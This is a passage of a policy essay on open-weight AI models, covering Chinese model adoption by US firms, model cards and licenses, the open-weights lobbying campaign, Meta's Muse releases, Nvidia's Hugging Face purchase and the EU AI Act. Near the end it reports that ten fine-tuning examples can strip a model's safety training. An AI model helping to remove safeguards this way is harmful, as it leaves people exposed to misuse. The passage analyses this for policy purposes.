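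Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, try to see past these horizons by collecting what organizations have made public. They started with 36 large model developers, searched Google for documents about them month by month, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in each document, such as supplying a model, investing or renting out computers. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and covers about 9,700 organizations, or about 4,500 if those that rarely appear are excluded. Anyone can search it online and trace each relationship to its source.

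The map's main gap is private deals, which public documents leave out. It also covers large model developers better than the many companies further down the chain, and its 36 starting points include Alibaba and DeepSeek but not Moonshot. Downloads are even easier to miss, because they may involve no deal at all. All three companies in the House investigation had attracted attention through a public statement or discovery. Chesky had praised Qwen in an interview as "fast and cheap", Fang had posted about Kimi, and a developer had discovered the open model behind Composer 2. A search for documents could find these cases, but it would miss a company whose executives didn't mention the model and whose software showed no trace of it.

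NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many companies are wary of advertising their use of Chinese models because of political sensitivities. A critical report about three companies that were fairly open may make others even more wary.

There are no good figures for the market as a whole either. According to the House report, Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading open-model site. But downloads don't measure use, since Airbnb could download a model once and use it 80,000 times a day, and some downloaded models are never run. Spending also fails to measure use when the developer charges nothing. In their letter to Anysphere, the committees cited an estimate, taken from a Medium article, that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had grown from 1 to 30 percent in about a year. Stanford HAI's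 *Beyond DeepSeek* also finds that Chinese open models are pulling ahead of American ones in reach, but cautions that adoption is inherently hard to measure.

### Evidence and political judgment

The facts about the three companies come mostly from the companies themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models. The committees' interpretations of those facts call for more caution. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar said that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". The letter to Airbnb says companies that adopt Chinese models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". These are political judgments, as is the comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment Congress later paid $5 billion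 to remove. The select committee announced the report under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

Some of the political claims have partial support. The chairmen find that China distributes open weights to make other countries dependent on it. They cite a Chinese State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and a phrase from researchers at a state academy about "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence of an ambition, but weaker evidence that American companies have become dependent. The chairmen warn that DoorDash estimated it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but DoorDash also said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. And if a Chinese developer changes its terms for new versions, companies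 can keep running the ones they have.

The letter to Airbnb also generalizes too quickly from DeepSeek R1 to Qwen. It cites CAISI's and CrowdStrike's tests of R1, which did not cover Qwen, and concludes that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese rules apply to it. Hirundo later found a security gap in one Qwen coding model, but only on a single task, and nobody has published a comparable test of Airbnb's customized versions.

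The committees became more careful as they learned more. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) mentions "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere. In the letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledge that open weights can give a company more control over its data and make it less dependent on a vendor. They add that even proof that Moonshot had copied American models' capabilities without permission would not by itself show that Moonshot's weights were compromised. The final report calls the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation there that any of the companies had broken a law.

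### What a model card passes on

A company that wants to know what it is downloading can begin with the model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a card and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy.

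The figure for safety information probably overstates how well the cards document safety. The researchers relied largely on searches for safety-related keywords, and they found that many safety sections contain only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and do not report how the model was tested. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. Developers also seldom disclosed in any standard way on the cards whether they had trained a model on another model's output, so a customer who knows a model's immediate parent may still miss an important influence.

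The figure for acceptable use policies is low partly because the researchers did not count Alibaba's published usage policy for Qwen. They left it out because neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the sample, so counting them would have raised the figure to about 40 percent. Leaving the policy out was reasonable, since a policy that the download page does not mention is unlikely to influence many users.

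### Why acceptable use policies are hard to enforce

About 61 percent of the 500 models had permissive open-source licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use, change and share a model for practically any purpose. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models in the sample under Apache 2.0. Suppose Alibaba found a company using Qwen in a way its usage policy forbids, and sued.

The company could reply that it had never agreed to the policy. Apache 2.0 is a one-sided grant of permission, so it takes effect without anyone accepting it. A usage policy imposes obligations, and Chae and colleagues explain that it generally binds people only with their consent or its legal equivalent. American courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to, and Qwen's model cards do not even link to the policy.

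The company could also point to the Apache 2.0 license, which grants broad rights and sets conditions for passing on the software but none on what people use it for. The lack of use restrictions is deliberate, since the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids licenses that exclude particular fields of use. The usage policy is therefore an attempt to withdraw permission that the license has already given. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which no human wrote, and a copyright license gives a developer little power if there is no copyright.

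Developers can avoid the conflict by writing the policy into a custom license, as Meta does for Llama, but they would still have to detect violations. Developers of open-weight models usually have no practical way to monitor how others use their models, unlike companies that run closed ones. According to the chairmen, some new Chinese licenses require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The developer would learn from these agreements who its biggest users are, but the public would not.

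### Closed models leave a private trail

When a company buys access to a closed model, the vendor has an account in the customer's name, receives payments and can usually monitor requests. An investigator with the necessary legal powers could ask the vendor for a list of customers. Moonshot could not provide a list of everyone who has downloaded Kimi.

However, the public does not see the vendor's records. A guest cannot tell from a chat window whether the assistant runs on an open or a closed model, and a company can put its own name on either. The vendor can see more of how its model is used, but this may require sending customers' messages to another company. Airbnb defended its use of Qwen by saying that Alibaba receives none of its guests' data. Keeping that data from the developer also makes the model's use difficult to trace.

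Once outsiders know the base model, open weights are more useful to them than closed ones. A security researcher who learned that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 could download Kimi, look for weaknesses in it, and check whether Composer 2 shares them.

### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the idea, and that it would apply to companies such as Airbnb. The rule was meant to discourage use of the models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Chinese Embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would "only stifle global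 AI advances".

When the story appeared on November 18, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, according to The Jerusalem Post. Two days later, the House chairmen recommended a more detailed measure, an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product and help buyers trace their origins. They also proposed a standard for recording where models come from and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work, with limited waivers. Congress would have to turn these recommendations into law before they bound any company.

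Disclosure would be better than waiting for an executive to give an interview. When CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code for some groups, people who used commercial software had no list of products to check. With such a list, journalists and researchers would know where to look, business customers could question their suppliers, and companies would have to find out which models they run. DoorDash counted 25 model families when Congress asked, which suggests that a large company can do this at reasonable cost.

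It would be less reliable further down the chain. Before the end of March 2026, a company that used Composer 2 might have declared in good faith that it used no Chinese models, because it had read only Anysphere's announcement. A bill of materials is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if every supplier keeps an accurate record. If a model passes through four companies, each with an independent 90 percent chance of recording its origin correctly, the final record will be right only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

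Customers would also learn little about a model's behavior from its country of origin. "Qwen" covers many versions, and a company that used Hirundo's corrected model would have to make the same disclosure as one that used the original. Customers would learn nothing about the system prompt, the filters or the fine-tuning. Because the plan applies only to Chinese models, a company could comply by switching to a closed American model, which it would not have to name. Its customers would know no more than before, and researchers would have less to examine.

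Suppose an Airbnb guest asks for a refund after a host cancels, and the assistant wrongly tells her that she is too late. A notice on the website saying that the assistant runs on Qwen might help her find evidence that the model makes such mistakes. But she would still have to persuade Airbnb, a consumer protection agency or a court that the answer was wrong, and she could already complain to all of them without the notice.

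## The 2026 campaign for open weights: Meta, Nvidia and human rights activists

DoorDash, one of the three companies in the House investigation, also signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 defending open weights in general. More than 200 other organizations signed it, nearly all technology companies and investors. Human rights activists were also campaigning for open weights, because a downloaded model can run without any company or government watching. Together, the two groups make the strongest case that releasing weights moves power to the public.

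### What the industry letter asked for

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated July 24, when people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share the letter. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting these models over safety concerns. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

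The signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on a downloaded model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect this to increase competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as model developers. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. The signatories also point out that closed models, too, can fail or be hacked in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a society relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure.

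They also concede the main objection, that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with similar abilities. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, as a legitimate technique.

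What outsiders learned from DeepSeek R1 supports the letter's claims about scrutiny. The claims about control are narrower than they first appear. The signatories promise Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on", but the control they describe belongs to customers and organizations, which can choose a model, adapt it and decide where to run it. A hospital could use that freedom to leave a bad vendor, but nothing in the letter would give its patients a say in which model the hospital chose next.

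### Who signed, and what they sell

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* launched with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 2, Willison counted 235 signatories, among them Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Together AI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. A few nonprofits signed, such as the Linux Foundation, but no trade union or civil rights organization did.

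Many of the signatories profit when more people run open models. AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026) explains that open models widen demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that run such models. Palantir has announced a product with Nvidia that runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models for US government agencies, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Companies like DoorDash save money by using open models for easier work.

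OpenAI's interest is less obvious because it earns most of its money from closed models, and AsiaOne reports that its executives have expressed skepticism about open ones. But OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, which did not commit any signatory to releasing anything.

Anthropic, which also sells closed models, declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he disagreed with parts of the letter because increasingly capable open models could help people use publicly available information to develop biological weapons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic published a report in September arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic can screen requests to its own models and close accounts, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model.

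Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its open competitors, and Nvidia would benefit from their growth. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't make either argument wrong. People who sell neither chips nor models also argue for openness. Elizabeth Seger, who has studied the meanings of "democratizing" AI and written skeptically about the word, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

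### The dissident's laptop

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI model's help. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. The company can read them, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no company has a record to hand over.

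His second concern is that closed models exclude billions of people because they generally require a credit card from a bank that the company trusts. This is somewhat overstated, since some chatbots have free versions, though these are usually limited. A downloaded model would also keep working if a company closed an activist's account or left the country. Gladstein adds that authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists who do without it will fall further behind.

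Other civil liberties groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union asks whether language models will be a centralized technology like nuclear power or a more democratic one like solar power. His answer depends partly on how many people can train new models and whether running models on local hardware is practical. Giandana Gigena of the digital rights group Access Now argues in *Openness in AI development* (2026) that openness can increase people's agency over AI.

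Gladstein's core technical argument is correct, and DeepSeek is a good example. Berlin's data protection commissioner found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully transferred users' data to China, and Italy's regulator barred the company from processing Italians' data. But as the Atlantic Council points out, open models running on a user's own hardware don't send data to anyone. Someone who would be in danger using DeepSeek's app could therefore run DeepSeek's weights on her own computer without the company learning what she asked.

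Gladstein overstates other parts of his argument. He writes that the dissident can work "with no fear of any information being leaked", but police can seize her laptop or infect it with spyware, and an assistant that searches the web or sends messages leaves traces outside the laptop. He also writes that no one can stop a person from downloading a model, but a government that controls the country's internet connections can block the website that hosts it. He portrays American officials as opponents of open weights, although the White House told Reuters that same month that it strongly supported them.

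The model may also work against an activist who uses it. R1 repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and CrowdStrike found that it wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned Tibet. After Z.ai launched a new model, HRF asked in its newsletter how risky it is to rely on a model from a company in an authoritarian country. Activists often have little choice. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that without two American models announced in October 2026, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one.

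### What the foundation's work shows

HRF's AI program at first mainly studied how dictators used AI, while also funding people who built open-source tools for activists. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), an earlier essay by Gladstein in the same journal, describes how that changed. In late January 2026, an open-source personal agent called OpenClaw became popular. It carries out tasks using whatever AI model the user connects to it. HRF and the company Finite then set up Agent Camp, which teaches activists in person how to use such agents.

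Over the past year HRF has worked with dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. According to Gladstein, activists have described what they wanted to their agents and received working software. They have made online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organizing protests more securely, and protocols for communicating when the internet goes down.

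These are an organization's accounts of its own program, and they do not compare the activists with similar ones who lacked the tools. They still make it plausible that agents help small groups do work they would otherwise lack the resources to do, but they are weaker evidence that the weights had to be open. OpenClaw can connect to Claude or ChatGPT as well as to DeepSeek, and a tool for prisoners' families is equally useful whichever model wrote the code. Open weights matter most when activists are making plans that they must keep hidden from a government.

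Hardware is a serious obstacle to that work. Gladstein calls a model on the activist's own device the "holy grail" but concedes that local AI is "still in the early stages". The small models that a phone can run are not powerful enough for the personal agents activists need. HRF and Finite have had better results with about $4,500 of equipment, which runs a model that serves a dozen people.

The largest models need much more. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, the open-weight model it released in October 2026, can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model's 816 billion weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes, more than the two machines' combined 1,024. At one byte per weight, they would take up 816 gigabytes and fit.

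Speed is less of a problem because the model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token. At one byte per weight, a machine must read 42 gigabytes per token, and each machine can read 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. But the two computers cost thousands of dollars each, and a dissident may want to avoid police questions about why she owns them.

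HRF writes in its own newsletter that anyone "with sufficient hardware" can run these models privately. A dissident without that hardware can send her requests to a company that hosts the model, but the company can read them, so she still has to trust a company with her requests.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a company, organization or state that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, organizing or voting, which he called voice. The industry letter and Gladstein's essay both argue mainly for exit. A business can leave a vendor that raises its prices, and a dissident can leave a chatbot whose owner answers government requests.

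Exit can make voice more effective, since a vendor has a reason to listen to a city that could move its chatbot elsewhere next month. But Hirschman also showed how exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways lost much of their freight to trucks in the 1960s and did not improve, because the customers who cared most about good service, and so were most likely to complain, had left, and public money covered the losses. Open weights could have a similar effect on a popular chatbot. If the programmers who notice its faults all run their own models, the remaining users lose their best advocates.

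The housing office's tenants have no exit in this sense, because only the office can replace its chatbot.

Private copies of a model also do not give people a way to decide together how AI may be used. A voting booth's curtain protects each voter from intimidation, but the votes must still be counted to produce a result. Similarly, if a million activists run local models, each has some protection from surveillance, but they still have no procedure for deciding together how the police may use AI to watch them or what an employer's model may infer from their job applications.

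### Privacy as a precondition of democracy

Gladstein's supporters can reasonably reply that Iran has no elected body that could oversee AI on the public's behalf, so activists must first make public oversight possible there. People who cannot read, talk and plan in private cannot build an opposition. On this view, the dissident's private model gives her a voice she would not otherwise have, and democratic control of AI may have to wait until enough people like her succeed.

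Hirschman's later work supports this reply. He had long thought that exit weakened voice in East Germany, because the state's critics kept leaving for the West. But in 1989 thousands of people fled through Hungary, which helped set off mass protests at home, and in a 1993 essay he concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other. The dissident with a laptop is better placed than those who fled, because she leaves only a company's servers and can still join the protest.

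This is a strong argument for keeping capable open models available. But a free press is also a precondition of democracy, and owning a printing press does not determine what the law should be. Even if people in Iran could elect a government, they would still need a regulator or a court to decide how a ministry may use AI on them.

Open weights also protect everyone equally, so police in a democracy cannot see what someone planning a cyberattack asks a model, just as Iran's police cannot see what the dissident asks hers. Amodei and Gladstein describe this same property of downloaded models but disagree about which users matter more. Their disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how much a given model would help an attacker beyond what is already available. Resolving it also requires a judgment about whose safety to put at risk, which affects people in every country. At present,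 a few developers make that judgment each time they decide whether to publish a model.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta became known for open-weight AI through its Llama models. The version of Llama 4 that it released for download in April 2025 was not the one that had scored so well on LMArena. Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on "personal superintelligence" and redirected the company's AI work. The next main line of models, Muse Spark, was closed, but Meta published the weights of a much smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer.

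On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert judges it to be the strongest American open-weight model by a considerable margin, though behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The release could have a large effect, because he has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. HRF had welcomed two earlier open releases, one by Meta and one by Nvidia, as a sign that users might get more alternatives to Chinese models.

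Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it was releasing the model because "we want everyone to have access to the best models". A few days earlier, Meta had announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Lambert thinks these two trail only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and roughly match the best models from OpenAI and Google. He also thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3.

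Meta may have good reasons to hold back its best models. It cannot recall open weights if a model turns out to be dangerous, and it can charge for access to a closed model. But Meta alone decides which models to release. It tested Muse Spark Open against its own safety framework and reported that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". A full evaluation report was due after the release, so outsiders could not have used it to object beforehand.

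### The Muse license

The license is Meta's own as well. Lambert describes its main conditions:

- products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse";
- a company that makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate license to deploy the model;
- users must accept an acceptable use policy;
- these terms also apply to derivative models and to the model's output.

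The license allows internal research and applications, and its commercial terms would not affect an activist running the model on a laptop. The revenue limit mostly affects large companies, including those that host models for others, and gives Meta a chance to negotiate a share of their income. The license itself contains the use policy, so Meta has a better legal claim than Alibaba, whose policy for Qwen is separate. But Lambert notes that the license is unproven in court and that almost no one followed a similar branding rule for Llama. He expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

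### What Meta can take back

Meta can stop publishing new models, as it largely did between Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open, attach stricter terms to the next one, or delete its official download pages. It also has some influence over the companies that serve the model to customers, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, because they are easy to identify and may need its permission or want its future models.

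Once Meta has released a model's weights, it cannot delete a copy from someone's computer, see what that person does with it, or make anyone install a safer version. For a dissident, this is the whole value of the release, because she can keep using the model even if Meta changes its mind. But she depends on Meta, or on a Chinese developer, for the next model, and one that is good enough today may be of little use in two years against a government with newer tools.

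Within 18 months, Meta stopped releasing its main models and then released a weaker one. Developers could complain or switch to Qwen, and the prospect of losing them may have influenced Meta. But no one outside the company could require it to publish Muse Wonder or withhold Muse Spark Open.

### Nvidia buys the place where people download models

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, so the site's owner matters in all of the cases so far. LMArena got the downloadable Llama 4 there, and users re-uploaded their celebrity models there after Civitai deleted them. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives the price as $12,930,300,000 and says that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models.

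Nvidia sells the chips that run most of these models, and it has published more than 500 models of its own on Hugging Face. As the site's owner, it could put competing chipmakers and developers at a disadvantage. Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the entire AI industry and continue to support models from every developer. He also promised that it would support other companies' chips and clouds, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face".

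Nvidia could keep all of these promises and still favor itself. It could make its own chips the default when a user deploys a model, or list its own models first in search results. A rule against requiring Nvidia's hardware would not prevent either.

### Who could enforce the promises

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) tracks Nvidia's promises, which it divides into four. Three appear in Nvidia's 8-K, the form on which American public companies report major events to their investors. The fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware, is supported only by Huang's word. Shareholders and the securities regulator can act against a company that misleads investors, but this would be an awkward way to enforce a promise about how a website will work. A developer who uploads a model for a competitor's chip has no contract with Nvidia that contains the promise, and probably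 could not sue over it.

Antitrust authorities have more power. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department could sue to block the purchase, or it could agree to a settlement with conditions that a court could enforce, which would make Huang's assurances binding.

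Nvidia has given this kind of assurance before. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. AI specialists worried about continued access, and Nvidia promised to keep the software open. The Justice Department has been examining that purchase too, Bao Yilong writes in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, an account of the Reuters report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bao adds that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and often takes years.

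The department answers to elected officials, so it is a possible route to public oversight of the site. But those officials have sided with Huang. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried by AsiaOne) that President Trump and Vice President Vance personally intervened in November to get him reinstated after he resigned over reports about his private life, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. In October, Bao had found no sign that Trump was directly involved in the antitrust investigation.

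As of December 4, the purchase still needed regulators' approval, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said Nvidia's leadership changes had not derailed it.

If Nvidia broke its promises, developers could easily copy their files to another site, and some surely would. But people upload to Hugging Face partly to reach its 18 million users, and that audience would be harder to move. Antitrust conditions could protect rival chipmakers and model developers from unfair treatment, but they would probably still let the site's owner decide whether to host a model of a real woman made without her consent, and how quickly to respond when she asks for its removal.

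## How the EU AI Act and the White House review treat open weights

Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own safety framework and decided that the model was fit to publish. Public bodies in Europe and the United States have begun to seek a role in such decisions. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers, and the White House has set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Under both, developers that publish their weights can have fewer obligations to the public body than those that keep them secret.

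### What open-source developers escape in the EU

The AI Act places its duties for models on the provider, the person or organization that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When a company uploads its model to Hugging Face, the company, not Hugging Face, is the provider. The duties cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

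The current law, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives it, exempts free and open-source models from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* fills in the rest of the picture:

| Duty of the provider | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
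| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
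| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a model is already highly transparent if its weights, its architecture and information about its use are public.

The second reason is only partly right. The technical documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. With such records for R1, a regulator might have learned which training decisions led to the model's political censorship. Naseh and colleagues could not determine this from the weights alone.

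The Commission accepts a version of this point. It keeps the copyright policy and the training summary compulsory because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. The public loses little directly from the exemption, since the technical documentation is confidential and goes to the Commission's AI Office only on request. Companies that build on a model lose more. The housing office's contractor could expect a closed provider to explain where the training data came from and how it was selected, but an exempt provider gives the contractor only what the model card happens to include.

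### Which licenses qualify

A downloadable model qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a model, such as a limit to noncommercial or research use, a ban on redistribution, or a requirement that companies with more than a certain number of users get a separate license.

Grok 2's license would fail this test. Meta's Muse license probably would too, because it requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to get separate permission. Meta would then have to meet the full set of duties for Muse Spark Open, even though anyone can download it. The Qwen models that Alibaba releases under Apache 2.0 are much more likely to pass.

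The developer also may not make money from access indirectly. A model does not qualify if users must buy a support contract to get it, can use it only on a website that shows paid advertisements, or must hand over personal data for anything other than security. Optional paid services are allowed. Besides the weights and architecture, the developer must publish enough about the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities, limitations and technical requirements for others to build it into their own systems.

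This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in one respect, because it requires neither the training code nor a detailed description of the data. One paragraph of the guidelines permits no restrictions on use except conditions about attribution and about sharing on comparable terms, but a later one also permits proportionate safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Stable Diffusion's original license, which forbids harassment, might pass under the later paragraph, but the Open Source Initiative would reject it.

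### Where the exemption ends

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, which may be before training ends.

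A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added. That rule makes particular sense for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

The standard for systemic risk depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects it to rise as those models improve. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by some months, so an open developer could avoid the extra duties with a model as capable as one that the Commission had classed as a systemic risk a year earlier.

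Counting operations also leaves a gap. A developer that distills a large model into a small one need not count the computation used to train the large one. The small model may have much of the large model's ability while staying well below 10^25 operations. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only after someone notices it.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that alters someone else's model becomes the provider of the altered version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats an alteration that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

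For many large language models, a simple formula approximates training computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is there because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

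- Original training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
- A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19.

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold for becoming a provider by a factor of 50,000. The number of parameters is the same for the original training and the fine-tuning, so the comparison depends only on tokens, and the company would have to train on 5 trillion of them to become a provider. If the housing office's contractor trained once on 5,000 letters of 400 tokens each, it would fall short by a factor of 2.5 million. The original model is also below the systemic-risk threshold, which it would have reached at about 24 trillion tokens.

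If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The fine-tuning in the example is about 800 times too small to reach even the lower threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it is looking mainly to the future. Perplexity's and Microsoft's modifications of R1 almost certainly did not reach it. Anysphere could have come much closer with Composer 2, because it continued the base model's pre-training. A company that reaches the threshold must document only its own changes and the data used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company takes on the heavier duties.

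A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. This happens if the original developer has clearly excluded the model from the EU market, and the company obtains it elsewhere and sells a product containing it in the EU.

### Small changes that matter

The one-third criterion spares thousands of small developers from paperwork about models they barely altered, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot". It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

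The test under the Commission's guidelines is whether an alteration significantly changes the model, and computation is only an indication of that. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk. But it has told companies in its own FAQ that most fine-tuning will not trigger a provider's duties, so it would have trouble penalizing a company that had relied on this. Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is also unlikely to file documentation.

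Ten examples were also enough to compromise a closed model whose developer sold fine-tuning as a service. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, this one could inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the account.

### What the contractor and the housing office still owe

Below the threshold, the contractor has no obligations as a model provider. It may still be the provider of the finished chatbot, which is an AI system. The housing office is the deployer. If the office is in an EU country, the Act requires the chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

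If the office used the model to rank applications for public housing, the system would probably count as high-risk. Under rules that do not yet apply, its provider would have to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The office would have to assign competent staff to that oversight and tell applicants that it was using the system. The Act's separate exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk systems, systems that must disclose that they are AI, or prohibited ones such as nudification apps.

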